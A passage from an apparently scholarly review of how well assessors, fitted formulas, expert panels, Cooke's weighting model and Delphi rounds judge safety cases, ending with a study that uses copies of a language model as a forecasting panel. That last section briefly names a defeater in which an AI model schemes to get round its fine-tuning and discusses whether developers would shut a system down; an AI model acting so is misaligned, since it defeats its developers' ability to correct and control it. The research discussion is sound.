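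These errors cannot be converted directly into a reliability because the paper does not report the spread of the answers. If the students used all six confidence steps equally often, an error of 1.03 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.82 and a ceiling on validity of 0.90. If their answers were more clustered, with a variance of 1, the reliability would be about 0.47 and the ceiling 0.69.

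The differences in the "formula" columns, 0.66 to 1.10 steps, show how closely the formula reproduces the students' answers, though Cyra and Górski call them a measure of accuracy. Each is the distance between a student's answer and the formula's result, and the experimenters had already adjusted the formula's settings to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They did not check either against an answer known to be right. If every student had made the same mistake, the experimenters would have built it into the formula and reported high accuracy. Excluding students whose answers differed from the group's also made the remaining answers easier to reproduce, though some of the excluded answers were plainly illogical.

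The paper concludes that the formulas did as well as the data allowed, because they differed from the students' answers by about as much as each student's answers differed when they answered twice. That comparison slightly favors the formulas. Both of a student's answers contain random error but a formula's result contains none, so a formula that predicted each student's typical answer perfectly would miss by only about 0.71 times the repeat difference. For independent lines of evidence, that would be 0.73 steps of confidence, compared with the 1.06 that Cyra and Górski found. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since one formula cannot reproduce the personal habits of several students.

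Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but object that the study used the same answers to tune and test the formulas. The formulas might fit new arguments less well, and holding back some answers for the test would have shown whether they did. Graydon and Holloway also doubt that a few students' reasoning about five arguments is a standard for all safety arguments, and point out that people in general may assess such arguments wrongly.

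### Several teams, one plant

Assessors who read the same document share its list of hazards and its evidence, which makes agreement easier. A more demanding test has several teams analyse the same plant from scratch. In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project, seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage facility (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work and compared the results.

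According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, another benchmark exercise on an ammonia store aimed to compare methods, models, data and procedures, and to identify the sources and size of the uncertainties. One team combined a nuclear safety department with the safety division of a chemical company, Solvay, so the exercise also brought together people with different training.

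Such exercises can show that some estimates are inaccurate even if the plant never has an accident. Suppose one team puts the chance of a major ammonia release at 1 in 10,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. At least one team is wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, both are wrong by a factor of ten, and any other figure is further from at least one of the estimates. In general, if two estimates differ by a factor of F, at least one is wrong by a factor of √F or more. If both teams say 1 in 1,000,000, their agreement puts no limit on how wrong they could be.

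Organisers can also find out why teams disagree by removing possible causes one at a time. For example, they could give every team the same failure rates for valves and pipes and ask them to recalculate. If the estimates then converge, the teams had mainly disagreed about data; otherwise, they differ in their models or in the accidents they thought of. A disagreement about which accidents are possible matters most for safety, because it shows that at least one team left something out or wasted effort on something impossible.

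These exercises estimate risk rather than the strength of an argument. Graydon and Holloway propose a version for confidence scores, in which several people would write safety arguments from the same details of a system and researchers would check that a scoring technique gives the acceptable ones similar scores. For the hospital pump, three teams could each write a safety case, and four assessors could grade all three cases by each judging method. If a grade means the probability that the pump is safe, it should not differ much between cases, because they all describe the same pump. If it means how well the document justifies the claim, the cases could legitimately get different grades, and only disagreement between assessors about the same case would count against the method.

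No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of assessors from several regulators on the same safety case. A regulator could begin by having a second assessor independently judge some of the cases it receives, but it would need many cases to estimate agreement precisely. With the 100 arguments in the earlier table, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.38 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, which includes both very poor and fairly good agreement. Most regulators receive fewer than 100 full safety cases a year, so they would have to use sections of cases or pool their results with other regulators.

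### Whether agreement implies accuracy

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise, because people who know how to judge a case should reach similar conclusions. The reliability ceiling is the mathematical form of this argument. Rae and Alexander apply Einhorn's argument to studies that compared experts' estimates of risk with those of lay people. None of the studies measured accuracy, but the experts' lack of agreement strongly suggested that their estimates were inaccurate.

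Einhorn's condition fits best when a question has one right answer. It fits less well when an assessor's job is to raise doubts, because two competent assessors may raise different valid objections, as the reviewers of the airspace cases did. A regulator should therefore measure agreement on the final verdict separately from agreement on the list of flaws. Assessors who list different flaws may each have found only some of what was wrong, but if they disagree on the verdict, a system's approval depends on who reads its safety case.

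Robert Ashton asked the converse question about accounting in 1985: does consensus imply accuracy? There is a good argument that it can. Suppose that the only thing two assessors' grades have in common is the real safety of the systems, and that their errors are independent. Then the correlation between their grades is the product of their validities. Two equally good assessors whose grades correlate at 0.49 would each have a validity of 0.70, exactly at the ceiling. With three assessors, one can even work out the validity of each without observing an outcome:

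v₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the grades of assessors 1 and 2, and so on. If the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.42, r₁₃ = 0.48 and r₂₃ = 0.56, the three validities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

The calculation fails if assessors share errors as well as knowledge. Suppose assessors 1 and 2 trained together and share a blind spot, which raises the correlation between their grades from 0.42 to 0.60. The formula now gives validities of about 0.72 for assessor 1, 0.84 for assessor 2 and 0.67 for assessor 3. Assessor 3 has the best judgement but appears to have the worst, because the errors the other two share raise their estimated validities and lower assessor 3's.

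Experts are likely to share errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, notes that the members of an expert panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. He examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, that had estimated 586 quantities whose true values were known or became known later. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The position of the true value within one expert's estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with its position within another's, so experts on the same panel tended to miss in the same direction. If errors in grading safety arguments were equally correlated, averaging 11 assessors' grades would reduce the error only about as much as averaging two independent grades.

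Cooke concludes that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Panels whose members' middle estimates fell more often on the same side of the true value had smaller percentage errors but were worse at stating their uncertainty, and neither relationship was strong. When he looked at whether the experts' ranges contained the true value, the effect of agreement depended on the panel. The experts who agreed most with the others were usually the better ones in panels whose members were generally good at stating uncertainty, and usually the worse ones in panels whose members were poor at it.

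These panels estimated quantities instead of judging arguments, and Cooke measured agreement relative to the true value, which a regulator does not know. His results are therefore an indirect test of the agreement a regulator could observe. They still count against treating consensus as a sign of accuracy, because a regulator would first have to know whether the panel was good, which is what the agreement was supposed to show.

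Averaging doesn't remove a shared error either. Rae and Alexander explain that averaging helps when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the true value, because the errors partly cancel. If all the estimates fall on the same side, the average is no better than an estimate picked at random, and nobody can tell from the estimates alone which case applies. Panels that reach a consensus by discussion can share errors in the same way.

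A regulator who picks assessors to maximise agreement could make the verdicts worse. Suppose the real safety of the systems contributes 1 unit of variance to every assessor's grades. Among assessors who trained together, a shared misconception contributes another unit and individual error contributes 2. Their reliability is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, and each one's validity, the correlation of their grades with real safety, is 1 / √4 = 0.5. If assessors from different backgrounds are just as error-prone but have unrelated misconceptions, each one's validity is still 0.5, but their reliability falls to 1 / 4 = 0.25.

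Averaging ten of the similar assessors leaves their shared misconception in place and gives a validity of 1 / √(1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. With ten of the varied assessors, averaging shrinks all the errors, and the validity is 1 / √(1 + 0.3), or about 0.88. But the varied assessors agree only half as well, so a regulator who saw only the reliabilities would choose the similar panel.

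## Expert opinion as the standard

Researchers often treat expert opinion as the right answer without checking how good the experts are. Some ask experts whether a judging method looks sound. Others use a panel's verdict as the answer key, as in the studies that scored language models against lists of defeaters written by people. Still others adjust a formula until it reproduces experts' ratings. In each case a method does well by agreeing with experts, so the result is only as reliable as the experts' own judgement of safety.

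### Asking experts to endorse a method

Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues proposed a way to rate the evidence in a safety case in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (2014). For an item such as a hazard log, an assessor answers questions about the people, process and tools that produced it and how well it suits the claim. The assessor can split an answer between grades, such as 50% "good" and 50% "excellent", or leave part of it blank to show ignorance. Software combines the answers into a confidence rating.

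The evaluation of the method used the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way of finding out whether people think a technology is useful and easy to use. Twenty-one safety experts watched a presentation and filled in a questionnaire, which asked whether the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. According to Graydon and Holloway, four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

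Graydon and Holloway doubt that these survey results show much. People who answer surveys sometimes say what they think the researchers want to hear. Researchers can reduce this by hiding their hypothesis, but the papers on the method don't mention doing so. Nobody knows whether the experts could judge the method's accuracy, either, since it may depend on subtle things such as how well analysts choose the weights. The experts might have usefully summarized experimental results, but there were none.

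The survey was also partly circular. Nair and colleagues based their questions on interviews with experts about how they assess evidence and on 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. Experts would probably recognise their own habits in the method and approve of it, whether or not those habits lead to correct verdicts. A better survey would ask experts for a prediction that researchers could test, such as how many of 20 planted flaws assessors would find with and without the method.

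Practitioners also endorse methods by choosing to use them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, who most often used review by colleagues, searches for defeaters, and checklists. The practitioners preferred methods without numbers and had concerns about calculated scores. Their reasons for not using formal methods of assessing confidence included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

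These practitioners were warier of numbers than the experts in the survey, most of whom approved of a method that produces a score. The difference may come from the questions, since the survey experts rated a proposal after a presentation and the practitioners described their own work. The interviewers also recruited through their professional networks, so the 19 practitioners may not be typical. Their distrust of scores is consistent with the counterexamples to numerical methods. Their preference for review is weak evidence that review works, because people also choose methods that are familiar and cheap. Diemert, Shortt and Weber urge researchers to confirm that methods are trustworthy.

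### Formulas fitted to experts' ratings

A fitted formula looks more scientific than a survey because its agreement with the experts can be measured. Cyra and Górski's formulas came close to the answers of the students whose ratings were used to fit them. There is good reason to expect such a formula to be more accurate than the person it imitates, at least when that person has some skill.

Suppose an assessor grades many safety arguments, and a researcher finds the formula that best predicts the grades from a few features, such as the share of hazards with test evidence. Write each grade as X = M + E, where M is the formula's prediction and E is whatever the formula misses. If E is only inconsistency, unrelated to M or to the system's real safety Y, then

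correlation(M, Y) = correlation(X, Y) / correlation(X, M)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so the formula is at least as accurate as a skilled assessor. If the assessor's grades correlate at 0.40 with real safety and at 0.80 with the formula, the formula correlates with real safety at 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses that clinical psychologists made from personality tests, and found that the formulas were generally a little more accurate than the psychologists. Robyn Dawes discussed similar results in 1979.

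The formula removes the assessor's inconsistency but keeps the assessor's systematic errors. If the assessor overrates thick documents, the formula overrates every thick document. If the grades are unrelated to safety, so is the formula's output. The formula can also be worse than the assessor, because E may contain insight as well as noise. An assessor who marks down the hospital pump because nobody considered a flat battery is using information that the formula has no term for.

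Goldberg could tell that his formulas were more accurate because he had the patients' recorded diagnoses. A researcher who has only the assessor's grades can measure the 0.80 but not the 0.40, and the 0.80 could be the same whether the assessor is excellent or useless.

### Whether experts estimate risk better than other people

The value of all these practices depends on how well experts judge safety. Rae and Alexander reviewed the evidence on a closely related skill, estimating the risk of major accidents. They point out that "expert" can mean someone whose opinion is given extra weight for their qualifications and experience, or someone whose forecasts are unusually accurate. Safety analysts usually choose experts by their qualifications and then assume their forecasts are accurate.

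Experts could forecast better because they have information that others lack, understand the causes at work, or are good at forecasting in general. Rae and Alexander find little support for the first explanation where accidents are rare. In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates in the population only slightly better than lay people did, although they regularly saw data on the subject. When nobody knows the answer until after the forecast, this advantage disappears, and experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

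Rae and Alexander blame a lack of examples and feedback. People become skilled at a task by practising it and finding out how they did, but someone who estimates the chance of a reactor accident will probably never find out. In their view, experts who say that a system meets a failure target too low to demonstrate are in practice endorsing the design and the development process, even if they express this as a probability.

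Knowledge of causes is a more promising reason to trust expert judgement. Engineers can predict how a loaded beam will behave or how a fire will spread, because a few physical laws govern the result. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood, local causal mechanisms. The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong doubts even this, and argues that knowledge beyond a modest amount does not improve accuracy. For the hospital pump, an engineer's opinion that the air detector will stop the motor in time deserves weight. The same engineer's opinion that the pump will kill fewer than one patient in a million deserves much less, because the death rate also depends on how nurses behave and on hazards that nobody has listed.

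Some people seem to be good at forecasting in general. Rae and Alexander describe a competition that identified "superforecasters", who predicted real events unusually well. But most of the events were political news, so knowledge of current affairs may explain part of their success. Rae and Alexander also say that only past performance can identify such people, and accidents are too rare to show who predicts them well.

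The studies that compare experts with lay people are weak. An influential early one counted a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist among its risk experts. Eight others didn't measure accuracy, and differences in age, sex and education could explain why their groups gave different answers. These studies therefore don't show that experts are bad at estimating risk, but anyone who treats expert estimates as the correct answers needs evidence that those estimates are accurate, and there is little.

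Combining several experts' opinions has better support. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review of forecasting experiments in which combining forecasts always improved accuracy and often beat the best individual forecaster. A simple average was often the best method. More elaborate methods are popular. One survey found more than 30 papers on maritime accidents that combined expert opinions through Bayesian networks. Most claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none gave evidence of greater accuracy. The average opinion of a large panel is therefore a better standard than one expert's opinion, provided that the experts do not all err in the same direction.

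### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, addresses the lack of feedback. Before estimating the quantity of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then give more weight to the experts who did well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi defend the method in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019).

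For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a low and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The true answers should then fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, pᵢ the expected share for interval i and sᵢ the observed share, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

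and find the probability that someone whose stated chances were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck. This probability is the expert's statistical accuracy. The table shows two invented experts with ten questions each.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between the low value and the middle | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
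| Between the middle and the high value | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.55 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges are too narrow. An expert could avoid this fault by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores. Accuracy matters more because the best expert's accuracy score is usually at least 10,000 times the worst's in the same panel. As a result, one or two people often receive most of the weight.

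Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the usual threshold. Most of the experts were therefore poor at stating how uncertain they were, though most panels had one or two who did it acceptably.

To test the weights, Cooke and colleagues set them using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 when two of ten questions are held back. The weighted panel had a higher combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result at least this one-sided would be about two in ten million. That figure assumes the studies are independent, but six of them asked about grants to enrol children in health insurance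 and four about antibiotic resistance. Even allowing for this overlap, the advantage is too consistent to be luck.

The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. Cooke and colleagues regard this as a modest loss, outweighed by the gain in informativeness. That may be right for a budget forecast, but a regulator who fears a catastrophe might prefer the wider ranges, because a range that wrongly excludes the bad outcome does more harm than one that is too vague.

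Cooke and colleagues also found that the weighted panels' middle estimates had a typical error about 37% smaller than a simple average of the experts' middle estimates, although they do not describe holding back any questions for this comparison. An equally weighted panel got more than half of that improvement by averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and then taking the middle of the result. The choice of what to average matters when experts disagree. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is unlikely.

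In another test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether differences between experts are just noise. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, about two of the 49 panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across the questions in one session.

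The dispute is about whether skill on calibration questions carries over to the questions that matter. According to Rae and Alexander, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that calibration questions mainly test skill in expressing probabilities, so someone who knows little about pumps but states ranges cautiously could outrank a knowledgeable but overconfident engineer. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration would disappear on the real question. The cross-validation results support him for other questions of the same type, but they cannot settle whether the skill extends to questions whose answers nobody will ever learn.

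The weights are also unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights using 560 different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular weights.

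### From calibration questions to rare catastrophes

Calibration questions cannot test the extreme probabilities in safety cases, because the scoring uses only the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values. Suppose two experts give the same three values for every question, but one thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the truth is ten times their 95% value, and the other thinks the chance is one in a million. They get the same score, although their probabilities for the outcome a regulator cares about differ by a factor of 1,000. By the rule of three, testing a claim of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions without an exception, but the 49 panels answered only 8 to 48 questions each.

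In the longest relevant test of expert forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects, which is more encouraging than Rae and Alexander's review. But Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters had little time. They also excluded kinds of event that happen less than 5% of the time over 25 years, and catastrophic failures of approved systems are much rarer than that.

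They also recalculated the scores for two events that did not happen. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. When outcomes are rare, a single event can determine which group appears to have better judgment.

A regulator could adapt Cooke's idea by using safety arguments with planted flaws as calibration questions, and giving more weight to assessors who catch the flaws without raising false alarms. This would test the ability to judge safety arguments more directly than asking assessors to estimate quantities, but only for flaws the organisers had thought of.

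### The Delphi method

Panels often discuss their answers before settling on one. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a controlled way of doing this. Each expert answers separately. The organiser summarises the answers, usually without names, and sends the summary to the experts, who may then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the organiser reaches a set limit. The anonymity is meant to stop senior or confident members from dominating.

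The answers usually converge, but this makes them more accurate only if the experts who are furthest from the truth move the most. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance that a pump model will kill a patient, in units of one in 10,000, and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The average is 6. After seeing the summary, they answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 7, which averages 4. If the true value is 3, the error in the average has fallen from 3 to 1, but if it is 15, the error has grown from 9 to 11, because the expert who was closest moved the most. The organiser sees the same answers in both cases, so cannot tell from the convergence whether accuracy has improved.

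Rae and Alexander explain that discussion should help with problems such as riddles, where everyone recognises the answer once somebody finds it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in this way, so a group may drift towards its most confident member or the majority. Discussion can still expose mistakes in reasoning and spread information. Rae and Alexander therefore recommend that groups share their reasons as well as their numbers, make sure that minority views are heard, and give members time to reconsider. In the example, the expert who said 20 may know about the flat battery. A summary that contains only the average would pull that expert towards the others without giving a reason.

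### Language models as the panel

A safety case for an AI system may depend on a forecast, such as whether the developer would shut the system down in an emergency. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, proposes estimating such probabilities with a Delphi panel of language models. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model since overtaken by much stronger ones, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points.

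The final answer was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less from round to round. Cooke's model weights experts by their past accuracy, but this rule would give a copy that ignored good evidence in every round more weight than one that responded to it.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, who had more recent information. Few proposals in this field have been tested against outcomes like this. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human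 ones, which may explain part of its advantage in calibration.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters to a published argument about cyberattacks would hold. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the concern that developers have little incentive to shut a system down, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round its fine-tuning. Over ten repeated runs, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points. They count this consistency as a strength, but 50 copies of one model share their training and probably many of their errors, so consistency is little evidence of accuracy.

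They want to use the probabilities to decide which doubts developers should address first. The panel clearly separates the doubt about scheming from the other seven, but the differences among those seven are hardly larger than the variation between runs. The panel is also far too coarse to support the 99.3% confidence that they calculate each part of a small argument would need.

The questions about defeaters also differ from the Metaculus questions that tested the panel, which all had a closing date and a definite answer. Nobody has said what would settle whether evaluation scores "miss real capabilities", or by when. Developers could restate some of the doubts as forecasts. For example, one claim in the cyberattack argument is that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day. A panel of people or models could estimate the chance that an outside body will report, within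 a year, an attack that went undetected for more than a day. After a few dozen such forecasts, it would begin to be clear whether the panel's probabilities can be trusted.
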